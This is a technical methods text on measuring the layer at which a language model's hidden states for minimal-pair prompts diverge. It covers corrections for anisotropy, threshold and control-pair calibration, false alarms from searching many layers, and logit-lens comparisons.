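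These ratios roughly reproduce the baselines others measured. If the shared part has length 1 and the individual parts have length r, the cosine is 1/(1 + r²), which gives 0.61 for r = 0.8 and 0.92 for r = 0.3. Ethayarajh found about 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers, and Timkey and van Schijndel found 0.885 in its last layer. The match is approximate because averaging over occurrences removes variation between contexts, but it suggests that a growing shared component accounts for most of GPT-2's anisotropy.

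In GPT-2, the raw similarity between two inputs can therefore rise towards the last layers even if their representations become no more alike in what distinguishes them from other inputs.

### Subtracting the mean

The most direct correction estimates the shared vector and removes it. Let μ be the average hidden state at a layer over a large sample of text. The corrected score is

cos(x − μ, y − μ)

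Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, applied this correction to compare each token's state at neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens. The subtraction removes the shared component. They explain it as a control for growing norms, but cosine similarity already ignores length.

Subtracting a mean requires an extra run over a reference corpus. The mean can't come from the pair itself, because subtracting the midpoint of x and y leaves two opposite vectors, and the score is −1 for every pair. A mean over a handful of inputs has a milder form of the same problem. The choice of reference texts also determines what is removed. Subtracting an average over all tokens leaves in place whatever is typical of the word "is", while subtracting an average over many prompts that end in "is" removes that too.

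Mean subtraction fails when the dominant dimensions vary a lot, because it centres them without reducing their variance. Timkey and van Schijndel tested corrections by checking how well cosine similarities matched human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still determined the score.

The random-pair baseline can't show whether a few directions will dominate the similarity score after the mean is subtracted. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have a baseline of 0.99 in the table above, but Holmström and colleagues needed 3,477 principal components (the directions along which the states vary most) to capture 98% of the variance in OPT and only 2 in Qwen3. Subtracting the mean should therefore work much better in OPT.

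### Subtracting the baseline

Ethayarajh corrected the score rather than the vectors. Let s be the raw cosine of a pair and b the average cosine of random pairs at the same layer. The adjusted score is

s − b

Subtracting the baseline b requires only one number per layer, but it lowers the maximum score, which two identical states receive, to 1 − b. That maximum is 0.4 where the baseline is 0.6 and 0.01 where it is 0.99. Adjusted scores can therefore fall steeply with depth even if the two states are identical at every layer. This weakens the evidence for Ethayarajh's own finding that GPT-2's last layer gives words almost completely context-specific representations. The adjusted similarity there was near 0, but the baseline was near 1, so no pair could have scored much higher.

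Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale the score to restore the maximum:

(s − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, identical states score 1 and an average random pair scores 0. In the shared-vector model, the rescaled score equals the mean-subtracted cosine. Let the shared part have squared length A, and let the individual parts each have squared length B and a cosine of c with each other. Then the raw score is s = (A + Bc)/(A + B), the random-pair baseline is b = A/(A + B), and the rescaled score is exactly c. Subtracting b from s without rescaling gives c(1 − b) instead.

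When the baseline is near 1, rescaling divides by a very small number, so a small error in the baseline can change the result considerably. A raw cosine of 0.995 rescales to 0.5 with a baseline of 0.99, but to 0.375 if the true baseline is 0.992. Park and colleagues found that the division can visually exaggerate the lower layers, so they plot raw values by layer and use the rescaled score to compare models. Rescaling also keeps the order of pairs within a layer, so it can't correct an order that a dominant dimension has distorted. Random pairs only measure how unrelated inputs score. Control pairs, whose difference should not matter, are needed to measure how a harmless edit scores.

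### Standardising, removing directions and ranking

Standardising deals with dimensions that vary too much. It subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardization subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every dimension has the same spread. It was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, improving the match with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. It needs a sample large enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each dimension. It can also amplify noise, because it gives dimensions that hardly vary as much weight as those that vary a lot. Because it treats each dimension separately, it doesn't remove a dominant direction that combines hundreds of dimensions.

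The method known as all-but-the-top can remove such a direction. It subtracts the mean, finds the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on, and deletes the first D of them from every state:

x′ = x − μ − Σₖ [uₖ · (x − μ)] uₖ, for k = 1 to D

The usual rule sets D, the number of components removed, to a hundredth of the number of dimensions, which is 7 for GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing components was generally effective but very sensitive to D. In RoBERTa's last layer, removing one component worked better than removing seven, and in GPT-2's last layer no choice of D helped much.

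The largest components are not necessarily the most informative. In Qwen3-8B, two components hold nearly all the variance, but Holmström and colleagues found that most of the information about a text's language is in the other components. Raw cosine similarity would depend mostly on the two largest components and could easily fail to reflect a change of language.

Rank correlation needs no reference corpus. It replaces each entry of a vector by its rank among that vector's entries, then correlates the two lists of ranks. An outlier can only rank first or last, however large it is. In a vector of 768 dimensions, one dimension can add no more than about 0.004 to the correlation, even if it accounted for 99% of the cosine. Ranking improved the match with human ratings in every layer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, though often by less than standardising or all-but-the-top. However, ranking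 doesn't subtract the component that the vectors share. If that component is spread over many dimensions, it determines most of the ranks, and unrelated inputs still correlate.

On this evidence, standardising is the best default. But the comparison used four small models from 2018 and 2019 and tested them on word similarity rather than minimal pairs, so it doesn't show which correction best reveals a small edit in a current model.

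### Right and wrong answers after adjustment

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an adjusted cosine to measure how distinctly Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B represent right and wrong answers. They appended either the correct answer or an incorrect one to multiple-choice questions and recorded the final token's state at every layer. The adjusted score is the cosine between the two states minus the average cosine of random completions from the same test set.

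The adjusted similarity was generally lower on two test sets that mainly require factual knowledge, BioMixQA and SciQ, than on two that mainly require reasoning, LogiQA and MathQA. So the models seem to separate right from wrong facts more than right from wrong inferences. But Wang and colleagues caution that the models may only be separating texts that differ more to begin with. A wrong answer to a factual question often names a different thing, while a wrong answer to a reasoning question is often close to the right one and similarly worded.

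The adjustment adds another uncertainty because each test set has its own baseline. If the right and wrong answers have a raw cosine of 0.95 in two test sets, but random completions average 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, the adjusted scores are 0.15 and 0.35. Part of the gap in adjusted scores between test sets could therefore reflect how varied their questions are. Plotting the raw cosines and baselines separately would show how much.

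The choice of token may also affect the scores, because the recorded state belongs to the last token of the answer, and right and wrong answers can end in different tokens. In a separate analysis of how many entries of a hidden state are close to zero, Wang and colleagues appended the same "Answer:" line to every prompt. In the lower layers, the rankings of their 24 test sets before and after this change had a correlation of only 0.37. They concluded that this measure depends on how the input ends. The same control would be worth applying to the similarity curves.

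### When a correction removes the signal

The main objection to all these corrections is that they may remove a component the model uses. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites evidence that massive activations steer attention and that removing them can make a model worse. Holmström and colleagues review studies in which anisotropy did little harm to clustering, and others in which models performed better after fine-tuning made their states more anisotropic.

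A component can be essential to the model and still be irrelevant to the edit. If it has the same value in both runs, it can't distinguish "France" from "Poland", so removing it for the comparison loses nothing. Removing the dominant component is a problem only when it differs between the runs.

The negation study is such a case, because the dominant dimension in the Gemma models survived the subtraction of one sentence from the other. Adding the negation direction to a hidden state makes the model translate a positive sentence as a negative one, so the researchers could test whether that dimension mattered. They set it to zero, restored the direction's length and repeated the experiment. The success rate changed by less than one percentage point on average and by at most four, so the dimension that made up most of the measured difference had almost no effect on the output for this task.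 Timkey and van Schijndel also found that zeroing the dominant dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet barely altered the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between the dimensions' share of the measurement and their effect on the output was smaller.

A correction can also remove the signal if the reference texts are poorly chosen. Suppose a researcher studies negation and computes the principal components from the test sentences, half of which contain "not". If negation has a large effect on the hidden states, the first component may well capture it, and all-but-the-top would then remove the difference under study. Computing the components from texts that don't contain the contrast reduces this risk.

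The best safeguard is to plot the raw and corrected curves together. If both fall at the same layer, the separation doesn't depend on the correction. If only the corrected curve falls, the inputs differ in directions the dominant component masked. If only the raw curve falls, the difference lies in the component the correction removed. The researcher then has to test whether the model uses that difference, as the negation study did, before dismissing it as an artefact.

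## Choosing the threshold that marks separation

A similarity curve yields a separation layer only after the researcher decides how large a fall counts. To see how much depends on that decision, take an invented curve for a model with 11 layers, measured at a token that both inputs share:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
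| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The similarity falls to 0.74 at layer 7 and then partly recovers. Real curves can have this shape too. *Beyond Logits* (2026) compared hidden states from clean and noisy runs of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 32-layer model that takes images and text. The mean cosine similarity fell to a minimum of 0.59 around layer 18 and rose again in deeper layers.

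For the invented curve, different rules give different answers:

| Rule | Separation layer |
|---|---|
| First layer below 0.95 | 4 |
| First layer below 0.90 | 5 |
| First of three layers in a row below 0.90 | 5 |
| First layer past the halfway point of the fall (0.87) | 6 |
| Largest single-layer drop | 6 |
| First layer below a control bound of 0.78 | 7 |
| Falls below 0.90 and stays there | none |

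All of these rules are reasonable, but a researcher who chose one after seeing the curve could report separation at any layer from 4 to 7, or no separation at all.

### Rules that need only the curve

A fixed cut-off is the simplest rule, but the same value is stricter in some models than in others. In a model with a random-pair baseline of 0.8, even a typical pair of unrelated prompts would not count as separated under a cut-off of 0.5. Even a high cut-off can miss a clear difference. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of several kinds of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reports perfect geometric separation between them at layer 18. Yet the average states of the different kinds had raw cosines of about 0.99 or more with one another, so a cut-off of 0.95 would have missed the separation.

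With a fixed cut-off, the measured layer of separation also depends on how large a difference is, not just when it begins. Suppose we halve every fall in the invented curve, so that 0.80 becomes 0.90 and 0.74 becomes 0.87. The curve keeps its shape, but separation moves from layer 4 to layer 5 at the 0.95 cut-off, and from layer 5 to layer 7 at the 0.90 cut-off. An edit with a weak effect can seem to separate late even if the model begins to process it at the same depth as other edits. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, a study of which layers of a protein-structure model represent binding sites. They simulate signals that start at the same layer but differ in strength, and interpret a delay as a difference in timing only if it exceeds the delay that strength alone produces.

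Rules based on the curve's own shape avoid this. The largest drop and the halfway point both give layer 6, before and after the halving. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) scores how well the answer can be read from the hidden state, and defines the onset as the first layer where that score is at least halfway from chance to its peak. The onset fell between 47% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. The curves jump within a single layer, so a threshold of one third or two thirds would probably have given much the same result.

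These rules always return a layer, even when the curve contains only noise or slopes gradually. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined late layers of a 27-billion-parameter model and found that each layer's correlation with the previous one was 0.997 at layer 43, 0.909 at layer 44 and 0.980 at layer 45. The paper describes this change as a slope rather than a cliff. The largest-drop rule would report layer 44 without showing that the change was gradual.

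A lasting crossing, where similarity falls below the cut-off and stays there, protects against mistaking a chance dip at one layer for separation. But it returns no layer for a curve that reconverges, because it also depends on similarity in the last layers. Requiring a run of consecutive layers below the cut-off is a compromise. The invented curve stays below 0.90 for five layers, so requiring either three or five in a row gives layer 5.

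### Effect sizes and classifiers

A standardised effect size allows for variation between pairs by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores:

d = (mean similarity of control pairs − mean similarity of test pairs) / standard deviation

Suppose that at layer 4 the test pairs average 0.93 and the control pairs, whose edits are harmless, average 0.95. Then d is 1 if the standard deviation is 0.02, but 0.4 if it is 0.05. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, but that convention has no connection to hidden states.

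*StateSwap* (2026) uses this measure, known as Cohen's d, to choose where to intervene. It compares paired prompts that frame a multiple-choice question as either supporting or eliminating options, and finds the clearest separation in intermediate layers. It then selects layers 11–20 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 21–40 in GLM-4-9B for its swapping experiments, without tuning the choice on task performance. This is good practice because it leaves open the possibility that the swapping experiments will fail.

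Conventional thresholds for d, such as 0.8, don't carry over to distances between whole vectors. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) compares sampled runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B that answered a prompt correctly with runs that gave a false answer to the same prompt. It divides the distance between the two groups' mean states by their pooled standard deviation and reports values above 50 at every layer by the fifth generation step. These states have 1,536 entries, and each group contained six runs. If the standard deviation is that of a single entry, two groups with no real difference would score about √(2 × 1536 / 6) ≈ 23, because small chance differences add up over the entries. The reported values are still higher than that, but a threshold of 0.8 would count even groups with no real difference as separated.

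Held-out classification uses the vectors rather than their similarity. The researcher trains a classifier at each layer to tell the two kinds of input apart, tests it on pairs left out of training, and reports the first layer where its accuracy clearly exceeds chance. This rule can place separation at a very early layer. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), classifiers distinguished texts in five languages with over 90% accuracy at every layer except layer 0.

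A classifier's success at an early layer may reflect only the wording of the input. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to predict, from the hidden states of a prompt, how much a model's sampled answers would vary in meaning. At the onset layer, the classifier did not beat one that used only weighted word counts from the prompt in 12 of 24 combinations of model and task type, including 9 of 11 for factual retrieval. With a minimal pair, word counts always reveal the edit. A successful classifier at "is" therefore shows that the country's name has reached that position, but not that the model has used it.

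### Calibrating a bound with control pairs

The most informative question to ask of a fall in similarity is whether it exceeds what a harmless edit produces. Calibration answers it in four steps:

1. Write control pairs whose edits match the test edits in size and position but leave the correct answer unchanged.
2. Score the control and test pairs in the same way, using the same token position, similarity measure and correction.
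3. Set aside half of the control pairs. At each layer, take a low percentile of the other half's scores as the bound.
4. Apply the complete rule to the control pairs set aside, and count how often it reports a separation.

Matching is hard with the running pair because it has no spare word of the right kind, but a longer prompt can include one. Changing "France" to "Poland" in "Unlike Spain, France has its capital in" changes the answer, while the same change in "Spain, unlike France, has its capital in" leaves it as Madrid. If every word is one token, the edit is at position 4 in both prompts, and the distance to the read-out position differs by only one token, because of the second prompt's extra comma.

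The number of control pairs limits how strict the bound can be. If a new harmless pair behaves like the 100 already collected, the chance that it scores below the fifth lowest of them is 5/101, just under 5%. With 19 pairs, the chance that a new one scores below the lowest is exactly 1/20, so a 5% bound needs at least 19 pairs.

Each layer needs its own bound. At a shared token, control curves start at 1, like test curves, so the constant bound of 0.78 in the table above was a simplification. If the bound at layer 3 were 0.97, the invented curve would separate there instead of at layer 7. Layers can also differ in how reproducible their measurements are. The emotion study's first run produced no verdict because its replication rule depended on layer 45 being as consistent as layer 31, but two measurements of layer 45 correlated at only 0.895. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found nearly constant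 thresholds across 48 layers, but they calibrated a classifier's score on shuffled labels, and that score need not start at 1.

Some studies already use parts of this procedure. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) takes pairs of nearly identical spoken commands with opposite intents, such as turning a bathroom light on or off. At each layer, it subtracts the average cosine between opposite intents from the average cosine within one intent. The gap jumps at layer 7 and stays high until layer 14. This comparison has a proper control but no bound, so it doesn't show how large a gap could arise by chance. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) sets its bounds with percentiles, counting the hidden state of a newly trained label as separated only if its isolation is above the 95th percentile and its extent is below the 5th.

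### The cost of searching many layers

A 5% bound has a 5% false-alarm rate at one layer. If a model has 32 layers and their errors are independent, the chance that a harmless pair crosses the bound somewhere is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

If each of the 32 layers had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the rule "first layer below the bound" would report a separation for about 81% of harmless pairs. A simple remedy is to make the bound stricter at each layer, but dividing the 5% by 32 requires at least 639 control pairs.

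In practice the layers aren't independent, since each one adds to the state it received. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested the effect on false alarms by shuffling labels to create curves with no real signal. A rule that needed only one layer above its 5% threshold gave a false alarm on 68% to 71% of these curves, fewer than the 91% or so expected from 48 independent layers. But a rule that required three layers in a row gave a false alarm on 12% to 17%, compared with about 0.5% if the layers were independent. The rate is higher because a correlated curve that crosses the threshold by chance tends to stay above it. Requiring five layers in a row lowered the rate to between 4% and 7%.

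In their simulations, synthetic data had a weak signal starting at stage 20 of 65. When the stages were strongly correlated, the three-in-a-row rule gave stage 1 as the starting point, while the five-in-a-row rule gave stage 20. The number of consecutive layers needed depends on the model's depth and how closely its layers are correlated, so five won't suit every model.

Permuting whole curves is a more general solution. Suppose a researcher has 200 test pairs and 200 control pairs. If the test edits are no different from harmless ones, the labels "test" and "control" are interchangeable. So the researcher shuffles the labels but keeps each pair's curve intact, which preserves the correlation between layers. For each shuffle, they divide the difference between the two group means at each layer by its standard error, and record the largest result across layers. After 1,000 shuffles, the value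 that 5% of these maxima exceed becomes the threshold for every layer. If the curves are measured at a token that both inputs share, the researcher has to leave out layer 0, because every pair scores exactly 1 there and the standard error is zero.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied a version of this test to Mistral-7B. It copied internal activations between prompts describing different demographic groups, at each of 32 layers, and measured how the model's predicted survey answers changed. Each type of group had 240 test items, but these came from only 12 pairs of groups. Robbani therefore averaged within each pair, then flipped the signs of the 12 averages in all 4,096 possible ways, with the same flips at every layer. Treating the 240 items as independent would have made the p-values several times too small. Similarly, if 1,000 minimal pairs come from ten templates, the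 shuffling has to move whole templates.

Other corrections protect against different errors. Marín controls the false discovery rate across layers, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the layers flagged. This suits a claim that most late layers distinguish right from wrong answers. It protects a separation layer less well, because one false alarm among 20 flagged layers moves the onset if it comes first. Cluster tests look for groups of neighbouring layers that show an effect together. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) cites work by Guan and colleagues that used such a test on LLaVA and replicated a deep-layer cluster on held-out data. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, avoids the layer search by testing a single number fixed in advance.

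A threshold that controls false alarms tends to place the onset too late, because a real difference may take several layers to grow large enough to cross it. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues cite evidence from brain-imaging research that treating the first crossing as the onset is biased, and that change-point methods, which estimate where a curve begins to bend, do better. They kept their own rule because they had preregistered it.

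### Null-calibrated similarity between models

Researchers who compare different models have developed a similar correction. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffle which input in one model corresponds to which input in the other, recompute the similarity many times, and take an upper percentile τ of the shuffled scores. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

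This resembles rescaling by a random-pair baseline, but uses a percentile instead of the average. When a study reports the best match over all pairs of layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and calibrate the maximum itself, because the maximum would still be too high if each pair were corrected separately.

Under linear CKA, language models appeared to become more similar to vision models as they became more capable, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, but it stayed at about 0.85 for a score based on which inputs are nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same approach, with a common permutation across layers.

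This calibration can't be used unchanged to find a separation layer. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets of states are unrelated, so it tests whether they are more alike than expected by chance. The "France" and "Poland" runs would usually pass that test at every layer, even after the model had clearly separated them. For minimal pairs, the null hypothesis should be that the edit has no more effect than a harmless one, which requires control pairs to test.

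### Thresholds in published work

Akarlar's study of hallucination applies a fixed cut-off to generation steps rather than layers. At each step, it averages the next-token probabilities separately for the correct and the hallucinated runs, then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The onset is the first step where the divergence exceeds 0.5. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.5 means that tokens drawn from the hallucinated runs' distribution are, on geometric average, about 1.65 times as probable there as in the correct runs' distribution. The definition includes no reason for choosing 0.5.

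The main result hardly depends on the threshold. The divergence was 0 at step 0, where all runs share the same prompt, and between 0.12 and 19.25 at step 1. The onset was at step 1 for 23 of 25 prompts. The other two, both mathematical, had an onset at step 2 only because their divergence at step 1 was below the threshold, and a threshold of 0.1 would have put them at step 1 as well.

The threshold of 0.5 still lacks a control for sampling. By step 1 the runs have sampled their first tokens, so even two groups of correct runs may have different distributions. Akarlar stored six correct runs for each prompt. Comparing three of them with the other three would have shown how much divergence sampling alone causes, and a high percentile of those values could have replaced 0.5.

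*Beyond Logits* justifies its noise level by noting that the resulting cosines, between 0.59 and 0.71, are neither too high nor too low, but it doesn't show that 0.8 would be too high or 0.5 too low. The paper also takes the minimum of 0.59 to mean that the clean and noisy runs never become semantically orthogonal. That doesn't follow without the cosine between unrelated inputs at the same layers for comparison.

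*Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) uses a cosine threshold for a more practical reason. It speeds up text generation by working with approximate hidden states and refreshing them when their similarity falls below the threshold. The cosine threshold worked more consistently across decoding steps and model sizes than one based on squared error, which needed more careful tuning. This is a good reason to use cosine similarity as a control signal when the aim is speed, but the paper cautions that two states with a high cosine may differ in details that matter to later computation.

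A threshold chosen for one measure can fail when applied to another. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) identifies tokens whose predictions settle only in late layers by comparing each layer's decoded prediction with the final one. When the researchers compared hidden states by cosine instead, with the same settings, the share of such tokens correlated much less reliably with accuracy, at 0.633 on one set of competition problems and 0.172 on another.

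### Selecting pairs by their output

Many studies discard pairs on which the model gives the wrong answer. If a researcher keeps only pairs where the model answers "Paris" in one run and "Warsaw" in the other, the final hidden states must differ, so observing that difference is not a new finding. The curve also no longer shows how often the model fails to separate its inputs.

Suppose that at layer 6, 60 of 100 pairs have a similarity of 0.80 and go on to get different answers, while the other 40 have a similarity of 0.99 and get the same answer. With a cut-off of 0.85, the 60 pairs count as separated at layer 6, but the full set doesn't, because its mean similarity is 0.876. The claim that the model separates these inputs at layer 6 is therefore true only of the pairs where it succeeds in giving different answers.

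Selecting which pairs to compare can also favour similarity. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compares hidden states for causal reasoning problems in English, Chinese and altered word orders, using only pairs where both predictions are correct. Similarity is relatively high in the final layers, which the paper interprets as a sign that successful reasoning leads to functionally equivalent representations. But the selection may have contributed to this, because final states have to be similar to produce the same correct answer. Plotting the pairs where one prediction was wrong would show whether the convergence is related to success.

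Selection is sometimes necessary. Akarlar needed both correct and false answers to the same prompt, and only 27 of 61 prompts gave at least two of each in 20 attempts. Another 13 always produced hallucinations, so the results don't cover how those hallucinations arise. For one of its patching experiments, *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* kept only the 84 of 100 attempted pairs where the model solved the uncorrupted problem, because a failure caused by the corruption can only be studied where the model would otherwise have succeeded.

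The safest approach is to choose both test and control pairs by their correct answers, which don't depend on the model, and then plot successes and failures separately. Dropping control pairs where a harmless edit changed the model's answer would leave controls that are more alike than pairs with harmless edits generally are. The similarity bound would then be too high, and test pairs would cross it too easily.

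### Ordering tests

An ordering test needs no similarity threshold. At each layer, the researcher checks whether an anchor input is closer to a paraphrase with the same meaning than to a distractor with a different one. For the anchor "The capital of France is", the paraphrase could be "The capital city of France is" and the distractor "The capital of Poland is".

*LAMB* (2026), which introduces a language model for Latin, evaluates text embeddings this way, though not layer by layer. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets the model orders correctly, and the mean margin is the average difference between the two cosines. The margin is worth reporting too, because a model could order every triplet correctly with differences of only 0.001.

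An ordering test gives the same result for raw and baseline-adjusted cosines, though a dominant dimension can still distort it. Wording also affects the order. The distractor above has the same length as the anchor and differs from it in one word, so in early layers it may be closer to the anchor than the paraphrase is. If the order reverses in a later layer, that is where shared meaning begins to outweigh shared wording.

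*LAMB* counts ties as errors. In a layer-by-layer version, every triplet would tie at layer 0 in models that don't add position vectors to their embeddings, because the states at "is" are identical for all three inputs. Accuracy would then start at 0% rather than at the chance level of 50%. Counting a tie as half correct solves this.

The researcher still has to decide when accuracy is reliably above chance. At a single layer, a one-sided 5% test on 100 independent triplets requires at least 59 to be in the right order. Searching all layers also requires a correction for multiple comparisons here, which can be made by randomly swapping the paraphrase and distractor labels within triplets, using the same swaps at every layer.

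### Reporting a separation layer

A separation layer is reproducible only if the report lets someone else repeat every choice behind it. With invented numbers, a sufficient statement might read:

We compared the residual stream at the final token of 200 prompt pairs, using cosine similarity after subtracting a mean computed from separate texts. We defined the separation point as the first of five consecutive layers where similarity fell below the 5% bound from 200 matched control pairs. We fixed this rule before computing the test curves. It placed separation at layer 9 of 32, counting the embedding as layer 0, with a 95% interval of 7 to 12. When we applied the rule to 200 further control pairs, we found a separation in 4% of cases. We excluded no pairs because of the model's answers.

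A study should also report the exact model version, the prompts, the code and which layers it measured. The list of layers matters because a study that samples every fourth layer can only locate an onset to within four layers, and five sampled layers in a row would span 17 layers of the model.

The interval comes from resampling the pairs, or whole templates if pairs share wording, and repeating the analysis each time. It can show that a single estimate is uncertain. In the simulations by Rahimimovassagh and colleagues, the five-in-a-row rule located the weak signal exactly, at stage 20, but the interval ran from stage 0 to stage 22. They treat such a result as unresolved. They also report a curve as unresolved if it never meets the rule, because assigning it to the last layer would present a failure to separate as a late separation.

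## Comparing the predictions decoded at each layer: the logit lens

A similarity curve can show that the two states at "is" have moved apart by some layer, but not whether either state makes "Paris" or "Warsaw" the more likely prediction there. The logit lens decodes a hidden state from the middle of the network as if it were the last one. This gives a provisional prediction at every layer, which a researcher can compare between the two runs.

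### Decoding a hidden state

The lens puts h(i, l) through the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U and applies softmax. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, write the first two steps as

lens logits at layer l = U · Norm[h(i, l)]

The model computes its real logits with the same formula, but first adds the outputs of all later layers to h(i, l). The logit lens sets those later outputs to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. At the last layer there are no later outputs, so the lens must reproduce the model's actual prediction, which makes a good test of the code. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports such a test, in which the top tokens matched more than 99% of the time.

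The method comes from a blog post about GPT-2, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). The decoded predictions often began as nonsense, became words of roughly the right kind and then approached the final prediction, sometimes long before the last layer. This was not guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its hidden state at every layer, compensate in its weights and still compute the same output, while every intermediate state decoded to nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to its input, which tends to keep the same coordinates throughout the network, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

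Some versions of the formula omit the normalisation. The original post's outline applies the unembedding directly to the hidden state, although according to a note for specialists, the plotted states had passed through layer normalisation without its learned gains. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the logits as U · h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, omits the normalisation from its formula for the tuned lens, a trained variant of the method.

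Following those formulas literally gives different probabilities. Root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation, which Llama and Qwen models use, divides a state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A state with 4,096 entries and a length of 6.4 has a root mean square of 0.1, so with all gains equal to 1, normalisation makes it ten times longer. A gap of 0.5 between two logits becomes a gap of 5, and the odds between the two tokens go from 1.6 to 1 to about 148 to 1. The order of the tokens doesn't change in this case, but learned gains differ between dimensions and can change it.

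Normalising twice is also a mistake. Some software merges the normalisation gains into U, but this option is off in the Tuned Lens library's documentation because the lens applies the final normalisation itself. For Llama-type models, the last state that the Transformers library stores is already normalised.

### Comparing the decoded predictions of a pair

The simplest comparison checks whether both runs have the same top token at a given layer. A more sensitive one uses the logit gap between the two answers:

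gap(l) = logit of "Paris" − logit of "Warsaw" = (u₁ − u₂) · Norm[h(i, l)]

where u₁ and u₂ are the rows of U for "Paris" and "Warsaw". The gap is the logarithm of the odds between the answers, so a gap of 3 means that "Paris" is about 20 times as probable as "Warsaw". *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses a projection of this kind to score two opposite labels, and notes that it is exact, apart from rounding, only if each label is a single token. For longer answers a researcher can compare the first tokens, but only if those tokens differ.

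The researcher can also compare the whole distributions. KL divergence does this, but it has no upper limit, and its value can change if the two runs swap places. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution, p and q, with their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

JS divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, for distributions that have no token in common. Suppose that the lens gives these probabilities at some layer:

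| Run | "a" | "Paris" | "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Poland | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The top token is "a" in both runs, so the model hasn't separated them if we compare only top tokens. But the logit gap is 3.7 in the France run and −3.7 in the Poland run, a 1,600-fold difference in the odds. The JS divergence is 0.24, about a third of its maximum.

The top tokens can also differ when the two distributions are almost identical. If "a" and "the" have probabilities of 0.301 and 0.300 in one run and the reverse in the other, the top token changes although the JS divergence is below one millionth. The logit gap between "Paris" and "Warsaw" is unaffected by such irrelevant changes, but the researcher has to know the candidate answers in advance.

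### The first layer where the top tokens differ

The separation layer can be defined as the earliest layer at which the top tokens for the two inputs differ. This rule needs no cut-off. Its main weakness is that it counts a difference in the first layers as much as one in the last, although tokens decoded from the first layers may be close to noise.

Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In early layers, most of the top-ranked tokens were outside the 1,000 most frequent. They write that this is probably because tens of thousands of tokens are outside that set, so a lens that can't decode the state will usually rank one of them first. When thousands of tokens have similar logits, a tiny difference between two runs can change which one ranks first. The rule would then count a separation at a layer where neither run has a meaningful prediction.

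The lens can also decode to the current input token instead of a prediction of the next one. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In such layers, the decoded tokens would not show whether the two runs of the running pair predict different capitals. Both runs would decode to "is" at "is" and appear not to have separated, while at the country's name they would decode to "France" and "Poland" and appear to have separated from the start.

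Most chance differences disappear if the top tokens must also differ at every later layer. Control pairs show how often the tokens differ after a harmless edit. If the candidate answers are known, it's usually better to plot the logit gap between them in both runs, since the gap doesn't depend on which irrelevant token ranks first.

### How much a cosine of 0.99 can hide

Two hidden states can be very similar and still decode to different answers. Take a model with states of 4,096 entries and set all the gains in its final RMS normalisation to 1. After normalisation, the squares of the entries average 1, so every state has length √4096 = 64. If two normalised states have a cosine of 0.99, the distance between them is

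64 × √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 9.05

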